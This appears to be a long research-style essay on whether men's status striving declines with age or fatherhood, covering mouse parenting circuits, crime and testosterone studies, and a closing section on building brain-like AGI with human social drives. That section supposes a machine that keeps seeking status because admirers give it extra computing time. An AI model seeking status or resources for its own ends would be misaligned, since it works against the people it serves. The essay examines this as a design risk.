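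The cells that promote care are in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, and many of them contain a signalling molecule called galanin. Wu and colleagues tested whether mating and parenting use the same preoptic cells by marking which ones were active during two successive encounters. About 70 per cent of the active cells matched when a mouse did the same thing both times, but only 20 to 30 per cent matched when it mated once and cared for pups once. Mating and parenting therefore use largely different cells in this area.

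The two sides of the circuit also suppress each other. Bales and colleagues report that damage to the central preoptic area increases activity in the rhomboid nucleus and makes males more likely to kill, while damage to the rhomboid nucleus has the opposite effects. In female mice, researchers have traced direct inhibitory connections running both ways between care cells and a neighbouring group of attack cells. This mutual inhibition means that a small advantage for one side can grow until it shuts off the other.

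Oxytocin, a hormone that the hypothalamus also uses as a signal within the brain, helps switch males from aggression to care. Male mice seem to need it for care more than females do. Miyamichi reports that males with impaired oxytocin production in the hypothalamus retrieved fewer pups and spent less time on care. When researchers activated the oxytocin cells in virgin males, the males stopped attacking pups and began caring for them, but only if the cells could make oxytocin. Activating these cells also reduced activity in the urocortin-3 cells and excited a group of preoptic care cells that carry the calcitonin receptor. Bales and colleagues instead say that the care cells were inhibited, which is hard to reconcile with evidence that activating those cells stops virgin males from killing pups.

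In fathers, the oxytocin cells receive stronger excitatory connections from another part of the hypothalamus. Becoming a father therefore changes the circuit's wiring as well as its activity, though Miyamichi notes that nobody knows exactly what triggers the rewiring.

### Turning killers into carers, and the reverse

Wu and colleagues put a light-sensitive channel into the galanin cells of virgin males, then shone light into the brain whenever a male touched a pup with his snout. They used a toxin to destroy many of these cells in other males.

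*Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied an overlapping group of preoptic cells. These cells fire more readily in fathers than in aggressive virgins because fathers' cells contain more of a channel called Trpc5. The researchers deleted the channel from these cells in some males before they became fathers, and added extra copies to the cells in virgins.

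| Change to preoptic cells | Behaviour towards pups | Fighting between males |
|---|---|---|
| Galanin cells activated in virgins (Wu and colleagues) | No attack in 16 of 18 trials; attacks in 18 of 19 trials without the light | Fell |
| Over half of galanin cells destroyed in mated males (Wu and colleagues) | 14 per cent gave care, compared with 75 per cent of controls; none attacked | No change |
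| Trpc5 added in virgins (Li and colleagues) | Males retrieved and groomed pups | Fell |
| Trpc5 deleted in fathers (Li and colleagues) | About half had trouble retrieving pups | Rose |

Most of the mated males without galanin cells neither killed pups nor cared for them, so mating can stop the killing even when care fails to start. Li and colleagues also found that briefly activating the preoptic cells with a drug reduced attacks by virgin males but did not make them retrieve pups. Care may need a longer-lasting change. In an earlier experiment, RIKEN (2015) reported that stimulating the central preoptic area reduced killing, but that the effect depended on how many days the treatment lasted.

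The results on fighting matter most for status striving. If the cells that produce care also reduce fights between adult males, one change in the brain could make a male both more caring and less competitive. But destroying the galanin cells left fighting unchanged, so these cells probably don't normally restrain it. The artificial changes also had side effects. Activating the cells that Li and colleagues studied lowered the animals' body temperature, and extra Trpc5 made mice dive repeatedly to the bottom of water tanks. The tests compared altered males with unaltered males at the same stage of life, so they do not show that an ordinary mouse fights less once he becomes a father.

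### A timer that counts days

Glenn Perrigo, Frederick vom Saal and colleagues at the University of Missouri worked out the timing of the switch around 1990. They let 28 CF-1 males and 20 males of wild stock mate, then tested each one with a pup on the same day and again after 7, 14, 21, 60 and 90 days.

Mating at first raised the share of CF-1 males that killed pups from about 50 to 90 per cent. Within two weeks, mating had stopped the killing in about three-quarters of the males in both stocks, and by three weeks almost no CF-1 males killed. Females of these stocks give birth after 18 or 19 days. Many males began killing again 50 to 60 days after mating, by which time their own young would have been weaned.

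CF-1 males went through this whole sequence without any contact with the female after mating. *Individual variation in the neural timing of infanticide and parental behavior* (Perrigo, Belvin and vom Saal, 1991) found that living with a female did not stop unmated males from killing pups, but the birth of pups in their cage did. Ejaculation itself seems to be the trigger. Males of some other strains rely more on living with the female, or on her smell and touch. Catherine Dulac, who worked with Wu, told the Harvard Gazette (*Parental controls*, 2014) that half of the males removed straight after mating still became paternal three weeks later.

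To test whether the timer counts hours or cycles of light and dark, Perrigo, Belvin and vom Saal (1992), in *Time and Sex in the Male Mouse*, kept some males on artificial days of 22 hours and others on days of 27 hours. The switch followed the number of cycles, not the number of hours. If a male switches after 18 cycles, for example, that is 396 hours on the shorter days and 486 on the longer ones, a difference of nearly four ordinary days.

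However, the males also switched in constant darkness, later than usual but still within three weeks, so they can't simply have been counting dawns. An internal daily rhythm could explain this, but a simple count of internal days doesn't fit the result in constant light, where males switched earlier than usual even though constant light usually lengthens a mouse's internal day. Perrigo and colleagues could not identify a mechanism. They also found that most males alternated between killing and caring for several days before settling on care, as we might expect if two circuits that suppress each other were almost evenly balanced.

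The males switched from attacking pups to caring for them without any change in pituitary or testicular hormones after mating. Testosterone still affects how aggressive they are, since castrated CF-1 males attack pups less and replacement testosterone makes them attack more. A hormone can therefore influence how strong a behaviour is without causing the change that ends it. The timing of the switch also varied with the males' exposure to sex hormones before birth, which fits the idea that hormones act partly by shaping brain circuits early in life.

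Perrigo and colleagues mated the same male mice at six, nine and 18 months of age. Each male took about as long to switch from aggression to care at nine months as at six, but far longer at 18 months, which is old for a mouse. If men's brains worked the same way, men who became fathers late in life would change more slowly, so the effects of age and fatherhood would not simply add together.

### Striped mice and California mice

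*Agouti integrates environmental cues to regulate paternal behaviour* (2026) found that male African striped mice kept alone after weaning tended to care for pups, while males kept in crowded groups were more likely to kill them. In the medial preoptic area, group living raised levels of agouti, a protein better known for its role in coat colour. When the researchers used a virus to raise agouti in tolerant males, they cared for pups less, and some attacked them.

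The effect was reversible. The Transmitter's *Single gene sways caregiving circuits, behavior in male mice* reports that keeping aggressive males alone for 16 days lowered their agouti levels and made them more tolerant, while hunger made no difference. Dulac, who was not involved in the study, described care in these mice as a default that some circumstances suppress, much as pheromones suppress it in virgin laboratory mice.

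The result is hard to apply to wild mice, though. In dry regions, striped mice live in groups of up to 30 in which both sexes look after the young, so living with others can't always be enough to make males hostile. There is no evidence yet that agouti works this way in other species, including humans.

California mice are evidence against any version of the challenge hypothesis in which testosterone must fall before a male can be a good father. They are monogamous, and pups in the wild survive better when the father is present, partly because pups depend on adults for warmth. Castrated males care less for pups, and replacement testosterone restores their care. *Testosterone pulses paired with a location induce a place preference* suggests one way the hormone might help. A male's testosterone rises briefly after a sexual encounter, which usually happens at the nest, and the pulse makes him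 prefer that place, so he spends more time where the pups will be.

### Brain scans of human fathers

There is much less evidence on men. *Neurobiological Correlates of Fatherhood During the Postpartum Period* found 29 studies of fathers in the first year after a birth, and only one of them measured brain structure.

In 2014 Pilyoung Kim and colleagues reported brain scans of 16 fathers, taken two to four weeks after the birth and again at 12 to 16 weeks. Between the scans, grey matter, the tissue that contains most nerve-cell bodies, shrank in parts of the cortex but grew in the hypothalamus, amygdala and striatum. The first scan came after the birth, so the study can't show how the men's brains looked before they became fathers.

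Magdalena Martínez-García and colleagues filled that gap in 2023 by scanning 20 men in Spain and 20 in California before and after the birth of their first child, along with 17 childless men in Spain. The fathers' cortex lost volume, but the structures beneath it showed no clear change. The study therefore doesn't confirm the hypothalamus growth that Kim's team reported, which would have been the closest human match to the switch in mice.

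The cortex may shrink because the brain is refining its connections, so the loss need not make it work less well. Bales and colleagues describe a study in which men who felt more strongly bonded to their babies lost more cortex. In another, men who lost more grey matter in the precuneus, a region at the back of the brain, responded more strongly to photographs of their own infant. Both findings suggest that the changes are related to parenting, but their effects are still unclear.

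In other scans, which measured brain activity, the response to infants in several reward regions, including the caudate and putamen, grew more in men who became fathers than in non-fathers. We would expect this if babies became more rewarding, though these regions also respond to other things. After the birth, fathers' motor areas responded more strongly to situations that might threaten the infant, so fatherhood could make a man readier for some fights even if he cared less about other fights.

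These studies don't show whether fatherhood reduces rivalry, because they tested how men respond to babies, not to competitors. Scans also average over very large numbers of cells, so they may not separate groups that sit side by side in the same small area, as the cells for mating and parenting do in mice. Researchers also don't know where to look in men's brains. Kumi Kuroda, who worked on the RIKEN experiments, said in 2015 that no region of the primate brain was known to be specific to parenting. A better test would scan men while they compete against a real opponent, before and after their first child is born, and compare them with partnered men who remained childless.

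### The parts of a switch

A switch like the mouse's needs four parts: a trigger, a timer, a gate and a new reward.

The trigger has to be an event that reliably comes before fatherhood. Ejaculation works for a CF-1 male because he cannot father pups without it. The timer then delays the change until the pups might be his. Without the timer, he would start sparing his rivals' pups as soon as he mated. Counting days works only because mouse pregnancies last a nearly fixed time. A programmer who copied the timer into a machine would have to decide what it should count.

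The gate determines whether a pup triggers the circuit for attack or the one for care. In mice, it seems to consist of the pheromone pathway and the mutual suppression between the two groups of cells. Since a virgin male already has both circuits, the gate can change his behaviour within days, without him having to learn how to be a father. It can also switch him back to attack, as it does when males start killing pups again after two months.

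A new reward would make the male seek out pups and keep caring for them. The gate alone doesn't seem to be enough, since most of the mated males without galanin cells left pups unharmed but did little for them. The evidence for this part is the weakest. In female mice, preoptic care cells appear to act on dopamine cells that respond during pup retrieval and help mothers learn it, but Miyamichi notes that this pathway's role in males is still unknown. Kohl, Babayan and colleagues concluded in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* (2018) that the galanin cells coordinate both the motivation to care and the movements involved, so in males the new reward may depend on the same cells as the behaviour.

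## Is the decline set by a clock or by circumstances?

Both age and circumstances seem to matter. In the largest study of fatherhood and crime, arrests of first-time fathers fell by about 30 per cent during the pregnancy and stayed about 20 per cent lower for three years. But men also calm down without becoming fathers, and marriage mostly comes after a man's offending has fallen.

The decline could follow a clock, which would make a man less competitive at a certain age whatever has happened to him, or it could be a response to events such as finding a partner or having a child. (The timer in male mice combines the two, since mating starts it and it then advances with each passing day.) The two explanations' predictions differ most for a childless single man of 45. He should be about as competitive as fathers his age if a clock sets the decline, but as competitive as a much younger man if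 circumstances do.

### A model of divided effort

A simple model makes the second explanation more exact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a man gives a share *m* of his effort to competing for mates and the rest, 1 − *m*, to parenting. His payoff is

a√m + b√(1 − m)

where *a* measures how much he can gain from competition and *b* how much children can gain from his care. The square roots mean that each extra hour brings less than the one before. A man who puts a quarter of his effort into competing already gets half of what he would get from putting in all of it.

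At the best split, he can't do better by moving a little effort from one activity to the other. This happens when a/(2√m) = b/(2√(1 − m)), which gives m = a²/(a² + b²).

| Man | a | b | Best share for competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single man | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| New father with few outside prospects | 1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| New father whose prospects stay high | 3 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Man who gains nothing from parenting | any | 0 | 1 |

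A child alone lowers the best share only from 0.90 to 0.69. The rest of the drop, to 0.20, comes from the man's poorer prospects with other women. An explanation of why fathers compete less therefore has to include both their children and their prospects.

Age doesn't appear in the formula. A man of 50 with the same *a* and *b* as a man of 20 should compete just as hard, and a man who gains nothing from parenting should put all his effort into competition throughout his life. Natural selection could still have produced a clock if *a* usually fell and *b* usually rose with age among our ancestors. Such a clock would have set roughly the right level of effort for most men, but the wrong level for a man whose life took an unusual course.

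The model assumes that a man divides a fixed amount of effort between competition and parenting, but he could put less into both and spend more time on leisure. It also treats the two activities as separate, although a father's rank may help him feed his children.

### When does the cost of competing rise?

Kanazawa and Still's explanation of male crime resembles the third row of the table. They argue that the benefits of competing jump at puberty and stay high for the rest of a man's life, because he can go on fathering children. The drawbacks stay small until his first child is born, then jump because his death or injury would also harm the child. The net benefit therefore rises at puberty and falls at fatherhood, giving a curve much like the age-crime curve. On this account, men "just want to settle down" without knowing why.

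The theory relies on the curve having much the same shape everywhere, which David Greenberg and Steffensmeier's group had already disputed in the 1980s. It also has a problem with timing, because American offending has usually peaked in the late teens, but the average first-time father in Washington State was 28. Kanazawa and Still reply that men probably became fathers much younger before contraception. This leaves unclear whether the urge to compete falls when a man's child is born or at the age when our ancestors usually had children, which would make the cause a clock. If the birth itself reduces the urge, later fatherhood should have delayed the fall in crime. *Has Postponed Entry into Adult Roles Modified U.S. Age-Crime Curves* found no later peak as Americans put off marriage and parenthood, which is evidence against births starting the decline, though they could still speed it up.

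Kanazawa and Still also have to explain why childless men compete less as they age. They concede that such men had nothing to lose by competing all their lives, but point out that nobody descends from them. This doesn't explain the decline, because men who did have children could have passed on the rule "compete until you have a child", and a descendant who inherited it but stayed childless would still be competing at 50.

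### Marriage

Criminologists have studied marriage more than any other event that might make men give up crime. The best-known evidence comes from men born between 1924 and 1932 who grew up in central Boston and had been delinquent as boys. Sampson, Laub and Wimer (2006), in *Does Marriage Reduce Crime?*, followed 475 of them from age 17 to 32, and 52 of them to age 70. Being married was associated with about a 35 per cent lower chance of committing a crime.

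Men who marry differ from men who don't, so Sampson and colleagues gave extra weight to the years in which a man's marital status was surprising given his history. A year of marriage counted for more, for instance, if the man had a long criminal record and few prospects. This makes married and unmarried years more comparable, but only on the characteristics that were measured. Bjerk, in *How Much Can We Trust Causal Interpretations of Fixed-Effects Estimators*, points out that a change in a man's circumstances or wishes can make him both less criminal and more likely to marry. If a man quits drinking, then stops fighting, and later proposes, the effect of sobriety could be mistaken for an effect of marriage. Bjerk used data on young Americans to show that this bias can be large, and that weighting may make it worse.

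*Does marriage reduce crime?*, a 2015 review of 58 studies by Torbjørn Skardhamar and colleagues, found that in most of them men offended less once married, especially when they were strongly attached to their wives. But none of the studies fully ruled out the possibility that the men who married already differed from those who didn't. Only a few checked whether the fall in crime came before or after the wedding, and in some of those it came before.

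*Understanding the Marriage Effect* (Lyngstad and Skardhamar, 2013) examined whether men's offending in Norway fell before or after they married. The study used police records to follow all 120,821 men who first married between 1995 and 2001 at ages 20 to 50, for up to five years on either side of the wedding. For a man who married at 30 in 1998, the estimated chance of committing a recorded offence was 3.5 per cent in the fifth year before his wedding, 2.1 per cent in the year he married and 2.4 per cent five years later. For serious crimes, the chance fell from 1.1 to 0.8 per cent and then rose to 1.0 per cent.

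Some of the fall in offending before the wedding is ordinary ageing, because the estimates adjust for the men's age at marriage but not for their ageing over the decade. Ageing can't explain the rise afterwards, though. Lyngstad and Skardhamar suggest that men with a tendency to offend get married during an unusually stable period, partly because women are reluctant to marry them at other times, and that some later return to offending.

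The Norwegian figures count against the wedding as a cause, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of the relationship. Norwegian couples usually live together before they marry, so a partner may begin to calm a man when they meet or move in together. Couples in 1950s Boston rarely lived together before marriage, so a wedding there may have changed a man's life more abruptly.

Whom a man marries also seems to matter. Andersen, Andersen and Skov studied 102,839 Danish men with previous convictions in *Effect of Marriage and Spousal Criminality on Recidivism* and found that marriage reduced reoffending only when the wife had no criminal record. If winning a mate were enough to end competition, her record should make no difference. The result fits better with the idea that a wife changes a man's company and habits. But men who were already reforming may have been more likely to attract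 women without convictions.

### Fatherhood and arrests

The evidence on fatherhood is stronger because researchers can test for changes around the date of a birth. Massenkoff and Rose (2024), in *Family Formation and Crime*, matched birth certificates in Washington State to criminal charges for 502,900 first-time fathers. They compared each group of fathers with men who would have their first child one to five years later. For example, they compared the arrests of men who became fathers at 22 with arrests at the same ages among men who became fathers at 23 to 27. They stopped using a comparison group once its own first pregnancies began.

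The two sets of men had similar trends in arrests until the pregnancy. Arrests of the expectant fathers then dropped by about 30 per cent, with most of the drop coming six or seven months before the birth, when many men would have just learned of the pregnancy. Three years after the birth, arrests were still about 20 per cent lower. These figures cover theft and other property crime, drugs, drink-driving and vandalism.

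This timing rules out lost sleep and time spent with the baby as the initial cause, because the baby hadn't been born. If the men had been settling down anyway and then decided to have a child, arrests should have started to fall before conception. Unmarried men account for nearly all of the lasting decline, and most births to unmarried American parents are unplanned. Many of these men therefore could not have reformed in preparation for the pregnancy.

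Massenkoff and Rose also compared fathers with 3,417 men whose first child was stillborn. Among unmarried men, the chance of arrest in any six months fell by about one percentage point more after a live birth than after a stillbirth, a difference equal to 17 per cent of the average. Grief could raise arrests after a stillbirth, which would exaggerate the difference. Even so, the comparison suggests that having the child matters, not just being the sort of man who is about to have one.

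The effect was temporary in married fathers, whose arrests returned to roughly the earlier level within a few years. Men's arrests fell by about half in the years before a wedding and then levelled off, which agrees with the first part of the Norwegian pattern. Marriage itself brought no sudden change. Married men may have had less crime left to give up by the time their first child arrived.

These results are weaker evidence about status striving than about crime. Massenkoff and Rose left out assaults outside the home because the coding seemed unreliable, so they did not measure the street fights that Wilson and Daly interpreted as young men defending their reputations. A father who stops selling drugs may want to avoid prison but still care just as much about being insulted.

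Monthly arrests of fathers for domestic violence, however, rose from under 10 per 10,000 just before the pregnancy to about 15 just after the birth, which offset half of the fall in other arrests. Women may report violence more readily once they have a baby to protect, but reporting doesn't seem to explain the whole rise. In a national survey that Massenkoff and Rose cite, 1.7 per cent of mothers reported physical violence during pregnancy and 3.1 per cent in the year after.

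Kanazawa and Still found a similar pattern in American murders in 1996. Men and boys made up 86 per cent of the victims of killers aged 15 to 19, but 51 per cent of the victims of those aged 65 to 69. They argue that men become less violent towards rivals as they age, but not towards partners they want to control. New fathers are also tired, short of money and at home more, which could explain the rise in domestic violence without any evolved motive. Either way, fatherhood doesn't make men less aggressive in general.

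Mothers changed even more than fathers. Their arrests fell almost to zero late in pregnancy and then settled at about half the earlier level. The physical limits of pregnancy can't explain a difference three years later. The model predicts the decline among mothers because a child raises *b* for both parents, while a theory about rivalry between men doesn't predict it.

### Does testosterone recover?

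If testosterone depends on a man's circumstances, it should rise again when those circumstances reverse. A father should recover some of it as his children need him less, or when he separates from his partner and is looking for someone new.

*Does a man's testosterone "rebound" as dependent children grow up* (2018) tested both predictions in Cebu, using saliva samples taken from 571 men in 2009 and 2014. Evening testosterone fell slightly less in men with older children, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.074). The men were only about 30 in 2014, so few could have had children old enough to look after themselves.

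Separated men had clearly more evening testosterone than men with partners. If separation raises testosterone, men who separated between the two surveys should have shown a different change from men who stayed with their partners, but the difference was not significant. Men with more testosterone may be more likely to separate, or the rise may be real but the sample contained too few separations to detect it. Harvard Gazette's *Marriage lowers testosterone* mentions earlier research in which testosterone surged when marriages ended in divorce, so it is still unclear whether separation raises testosterone.

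There is better evidence that testosterone recovers after a birth. *Neurobiological Correlates of Fatherhood During the Postpartum Period* describes several studies in which it rose again over the following months, and one in which it rose by 15 per cent in the two days after the birth. A drop that begins to reverse so soon looks like a response to the birth itself, and it is too brief to explain why a man is calmer ten years later.

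The decline may not require daily contact with the child. *Longitudinal Perspectives on Fathers’ Residence Status, Time Allocation, and Testosterone* (Gettler, McDade and colleagues, 2015) found that Cebu men who increased their hours of childcare tended to lose testosterone. But evening testosterone also fell more in new fathers who lived apart from their children than in men who were already fathers and lived with their children throughout the study. Arrests similarly stayed low among unmarried fathers, even though most unmarried parents separate within five years.

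*Testosterone Levels Are Negatively Associated with Childlessness in Males* (Pollet, Cobey and van der Meij, 2013) found that, among 754 elderly American men, fathers still had less testosterone than childless men, though their children had presumably grown up. Either fatherhood has a lasting effect, or the men who became fathers already differed. The simplest version of the second explanation is that they had less testosterone to begin with. The Cebu study is evidence against that, since men there with more testosterone were more likely to become fathers.

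### BaYaka and Bondongo fathers

What a good father does varies between societies, as two neighbouring peoples in the Republic of the Congo show. The BaYaka are foragers who share food widely, look after one another's children and discourage anyone from claiming high status. Fathers among the closely related Aka hold their infants for 22 per cent of the day when living in the forest. The Bondongo fish and farm, and Boyette (2019) describes them as sharing childcare and resources less than the BaYaka and being more unequal. Bondongo fathers do little hands-on care of small children, and others value them mainly as providers.

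*Testosterone, fatherhood, and what it means for masculinity* (Saxbe, 2026) reports that the best-rated BaYaka fathers have the lowest testosterone, while the best-rated Bondongo fathers have the highest. Gettler, whose team did the research, told Saxbe that Bondongo men provide for their families through dangerous work, such as clearing forest for farmland, so for them competing and caring for children go together.

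The published figures are less clear. For *Sharing and caring* (2020), Gettler, Lew-Levy and colleagues had men rate other fathers in their own community, and measured testosterone in saliva from 29 BaYaka and 16 Bondongo fathers. Among the BaYaka, a man rated one standard deviation higher for sharing had 0.52 standard deviations less testosterone, after adjustment for age, body fat and number of children. For providing, the difference was 0.20 standard deviations, and its confidence interval just included zero. Men rated as better teachers of their children did not have significantly less testosterone after the adjustment.

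Among the Bondongo, better providers tended to have more testosterone. But the slopes in the two communities differed by 0.24, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.54, so the study doesn't establish that the relationship differs between them. Age also complicates the BaYaka result, because older men had less testosterone and much better ratings for sharing, and 29 men are too few to separate the influence of age from that of sharing well. The clearest finding common to both peoples was that men who quarrelled more with their wives had more testosterone.

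If the contrast holds up in larger samples, fatherhood would not always make men less competitive. Where a father's rank and daring bring in food, effort spent on competing is partly parenting effort, so the model can't cleanly divide the two into *m* and 1 − *m*. We would then expect new fathers to become less competitive among the BaYaka but not necessarily among the Bondongo. This hasn't been tested directly in either community, because nobody measured the men's competitiveness or followed them from before their first child.

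### Men with several wives

Polygynous men offer a good test of whether having children or losing mating prospects does more to reduce a father's striving. A father looking for a second wife fits the third row of the table, where the best share is 0.69 instead of 0.20. If lost prospects matter more, he should stay nearly as competitive as a single man. If a clock or the birth of a child sets the decline, having several wives should make little difference.

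The direct evidence is thin and mixed, and it concerns testosterone rather than behaviour. In 2003 Peter Gray reported that Swahili men in Lamu, Kenya, who had more than one wife had more testosterone than other men there. But in 2007 Gray and colleagues found no such difference among Ariaal herders, also in Kenya. Ariaal men tend to take a second wife when they are older and own enough livestock. If a man gets his second wife through wealth and family negotiation, he may not need to compete for her in a way that raises testosterone.

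If polygynous men had higher testosterone, that could also have more than one cause. *Do testosterone declines during the transition to marriage and fatherhood* (2013) found that among new husbands and fathers in Cebu, those whose testosterone fell least had sex with their wives most often. A man with two wives might have more testosterone because he has more sex, whether or not he is pursuing anyone else. Similarly, Pollet and colleagues found that elderly American fathers with more children had more testosterone, even after adjusting for how many sexual partners the men reported.

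Kanazawa and Still report that the extent of polygyny in a country predicts its rates of murder, rape and robbery. They name Swaziland, Lesotho and Papua New Guinea among the countries with high levels of both polygyny and murder. These countries also differ from monogamous ones in wealth, policing and much else. Even if polygyny does increase violence, poor young men who cannot find wives could be committing it, so national crime rates don't show whether husbands with several wives stay competitive.

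### Clocked, cue-triggered and learned parts

The decline probably has several parts with different causes. One part may follow a biological clock and arrive with age. Another may be an inborn response to an event such as a partner's pregnancy. A third may be learned from experience, as when a man discovers that a steady job earns him more respect than fighting does.

A clock may set part of the decline, since it appears even in men whose circumstances haven't changed. In Detroit, killing varied greatly with age among both single and married men, so marriage alone doesn't explain the pattern. Willingness to compete also fell with age at much the same rate after Buser and colleagues controlled for marriage. Maturing self-control is a plausible clock up to the mid-twenties, but the evidence for one after that is weak. Testosterone falls with age in rich countries, but *A meta-analysis of the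 association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* notes that it may not do so in non-industrialized populations. In Washington, arrests of men in the years before fatherhood were stable or fell only slightly. A slow decline with age could also easily be learning, since a man of 45 has had more years to learn from his mistakes than a man of 25. Researchers looking for a clock would need to follow men who stay single and childless, and record changes in their prospects and habits as well as their ages.

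The evidence that a cue matters is strongest for a first pregnancy. Men's arrests fall suddenly after news of the pregnancy, and the estimate is based on hundreds of thousands of men, but the fall is modest. Even if homicide fell by the same proportion, which nobody has tested, a lasting drop of 20 per cent would account for less than half of the 45 per cent fall in Australian men's homicide rate between ages 18–24 and 35–49.

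The response to pregnancy is much less certain to be inborn. A mouse can't know what mating leads to, so it needs a timer. A man who hears that his girlfriend is pregnant can work out that he now has more to lose from a prison sentence, and he needs no special circuit to act on that. Adoptive fathers could help separate the two explanations, because they foresee the same duties without a partner's pregnancy. If their arrests fell just as sharply when they learned that a child was coming, foresight would be the more likely cause.

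Learning has wide but indirect support as a cause of the decline. *Understanding Desistance from Crime*, a review by Laub and Sampson, names ageing, a good marriage, stable legal work and a decision to "go straight" as the main influences on men who give up crime. All but ageing involve habits, company or a changed view of what crime is worth. The men Sampson and colleagues interviewed described spending evenings at home instead of with friends, and came to think of themselves as family men. But people's accounts of why they changed are not very reliable, and men who already wanted to change may have sought out the wife and the job.

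Arrest records give a better clue. Massenkoff and Rose found that a first child brought a lasting fall of 25 to 30 per cent in fathers' arrests, while a second brought only a brief fall among the same men. Men seem to change mainly once, whereas a male mouse goes through his switch again each time he mates. The change in men also seems to last at least three years, even though many of them no longer live with the child. We would expect this if a first child leads a man to form new habits or want different things, and those changes last without the event that prompted them.

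## Would a brain-like AGI inherit the decline?

A brain-like AGI would probably not inherit the decline unless its programmers copied it deliberately. If they gave a machine human social drives, it could go on seeking status as a young man does, because without a partner, infant or ageing body, it would never go through the changes that seem to reduce status striving in men. If they instead emulated the whole brain of a 50-year-old man, the machine would start with whatever decline he had already undergone.

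This section, including the table, consists of inferences from research on men, mice and current AI systems. Published work covers parts of the question. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes which human drives its author would copy into a machine, and *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, forecasts how emulated people would live and work. The table considers the clocked, cue-triggered and learned parts of the decline under five ways of copying a person.

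| What programmers copy | Clocked part | Cue-triggered part | Learned part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive circuits with their timers and hormone inputs | Runs at a speed that depends on what the timer counts | Waits for events that never come | Depends on the machine's own experience |
| Drive circuits frozen at one life stage | Stops at that stage | Stays as it was at that stage | Depends on the machine's own experience |
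| One person's whole brain | Keeps its effects up to the scan | Keeps its effects up to the scan | Kept |
| Human text or behaviour | Absent | Absent, though a word such as "retired" can imitate it | Present as knowledge of how people of each age behave |
| A reward function without status drives | Has nothing to reduce | Has nothing to reduce | The machine may still learn when rank is useful |

### Copying the circuits and their timers

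If part of the decline is inborn, the rules for it are probably in the steering subsystem. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) review atlases of the mouse brain and note that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many more distinct cell types than the cortex. They compare these regions to "business logic", the part of a company's software that handles specific requirements such as tax codes. In their account, the steering subsystem also adjusts the strength of competing drives during life, in response to triggers such as puberty, body fat and dominance, much as a program updates a variable.

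The brain could therefore contain one rule that makes rank rewarding and another that later turns the reward down. But Chen and Macosko do not include fatherhood among their examples, and they thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, so their paper is not independent support for his model.

A programmer could easily copy the rule that produces the drive for rank without the rule that reduces it. The resulting machine might seem normal for years, whereas one without the drive would behave differently from a person on its first day.

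Copying the hormone inputs would probably matter less, given how weakly adult testosterone seems to affect men's competitiveness.

The machine would have the cue-triggered part, but nothing would trigger it. It would stay in its starting state for as long as it ran, like a male mouse that never mates. If it wanted rank and had nobody to care for, it would resemble a man who gains nothing from parenting in the model of divided effort, except that its work might compete for its time.

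Programmers could supply a substitute cue, such as the start of a long assignment looking after somebody. This might work if men's response to a first pregnancy is inborn, because a signal could then trigger it. It would work less well if men change because they realise they now have more to lose. A machine that knows it has a new user still has no prison sentence to fear and no child who would suffer if it died.

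A copied timer could also go off at the wrong point in the machine's life. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate has warmed, the plants' timing has shifted, but the caribou still follow day length. A machine is even more vulnerable to this kind of mismatch, because its owners can change how fast it thinks.

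### A timer at 100 times human speed

An invented example shows how much depends on what the timer counts. Suppose a machine's reward function multiplies every reward for status by a weight *w*, which falls in a straight line from 1.0 at the setting for age 20 to 0.4 at the setting for age 50:

w = 1 − 0.02 × (age − 20)

Suppose also that the machine thinks 100 times as fast as a person, a figure Byrnes uses loosely when he imagines an AGI doing his own research. It would then gain 100 subjective years of experience each calendar year.

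| What the timer counts | Calendar time to reach the setting for age 50 | Experience by then |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30 years | 3,000 subjective years |
| Subjective years | About 110 days | 30 subjective years |

With a calendar timer, the machine would spend its first 100 subjective years with *w* between 1.0 and 0.98, so its status striving would stay close to a 20-year-old's throughout. With a timer that counts experience, it would go through the whole decline in under four months. Safety testers in the first week would find a *w* of at least 0.96, but customers four months later would be using a machine with a *w* of 0.4.

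Unlike a man, a machine can be restored from an old copy, which sets back either timer if the copy includes the timer's count. Suppose engineers use the timer of experience and save a copy after 37 days, when the weight *w* is about 0.8. If something goes wrong on day 110 and they restore that copy, the weight jumps from 0.4 back to 0.8. They could avoid this by calculating the machine's age from a fixed start date and an outside calendar, but the restored copy would then have an older machine's drives without its experience.

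A lower weight also does not guarantee less striving, and a gradual timer can cause a sudden change in behaviour. For example, the machine might choose between spending an hour impressing people, for 5 units of status reward, and doing useful work, for 3 units of another reward. It prefers to impress people while 5*w* is greater than 3, which holds until *w* falls to 0.6 at the setting for age 40. After that, it prefers to work.

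Now suppose that people who admire the machine also give it extra computing time, worth 2 units. An hour spent impressing them is then worth 5*w* + 2, which is still 4 units at the setting for age 50, so the machine never changes its preference. It wants status less for its own sake but seeks it just as hard, because status now brings it computing time. Some ambitious men in their fifties may also want status less for its own sake but keep seeking it because it is useful.

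The timer also works only if the machine keeps learning from its rewards. Turning down *w* reduces future rewards, but the habits and desires already learned remain until new experience changes them. Byrnes considers stopping some of this learning at a chosen point, since a machine that learns forever from an imperfect signal may eventually learn the wrong thing. If programmers stopped the learning driven by status rewards, lowering *w* afterwards would have little effect.

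### Freezing the circuits at one life stage

Programmers might copy the drive circuits as they are in an adult brain and leave out whatever changes them over a lifetime. This could easily happen by accident, because a map of a brain shows how it is wired on one day. A machine built from a map of a 22-year-old's hypothalamus could keep his drives indefinitely.

Copying an older man's circuits would make an AGI strive less for status only if the decline changes those circuits, and there is little evidence that it does. In the before-and-after scans of new fathers, only the cortex clearly changed, so fatherhood may mostly affect the learning subsystem, which programmers would not copy. The scans could have missed small changes in the hypothalamus, though.

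If the decline is mostly learned, a calm man of 50 might have nearly the same steering circuits he had at 20. A machine that started with those circuits would be calm only after learning what he learned.

A brain-like AGI might not learn the same lessons. A man who starts fights can lose an eye, a job or his freedom, and he cannot undo these losses. A machine whose owners keep copies of it risks less, because after it lost a contest they could restore it with no memory of the defeat. On the other hand, a fast machine could go through many more contests than a man does, and might learn sooner which ones were worth entering.

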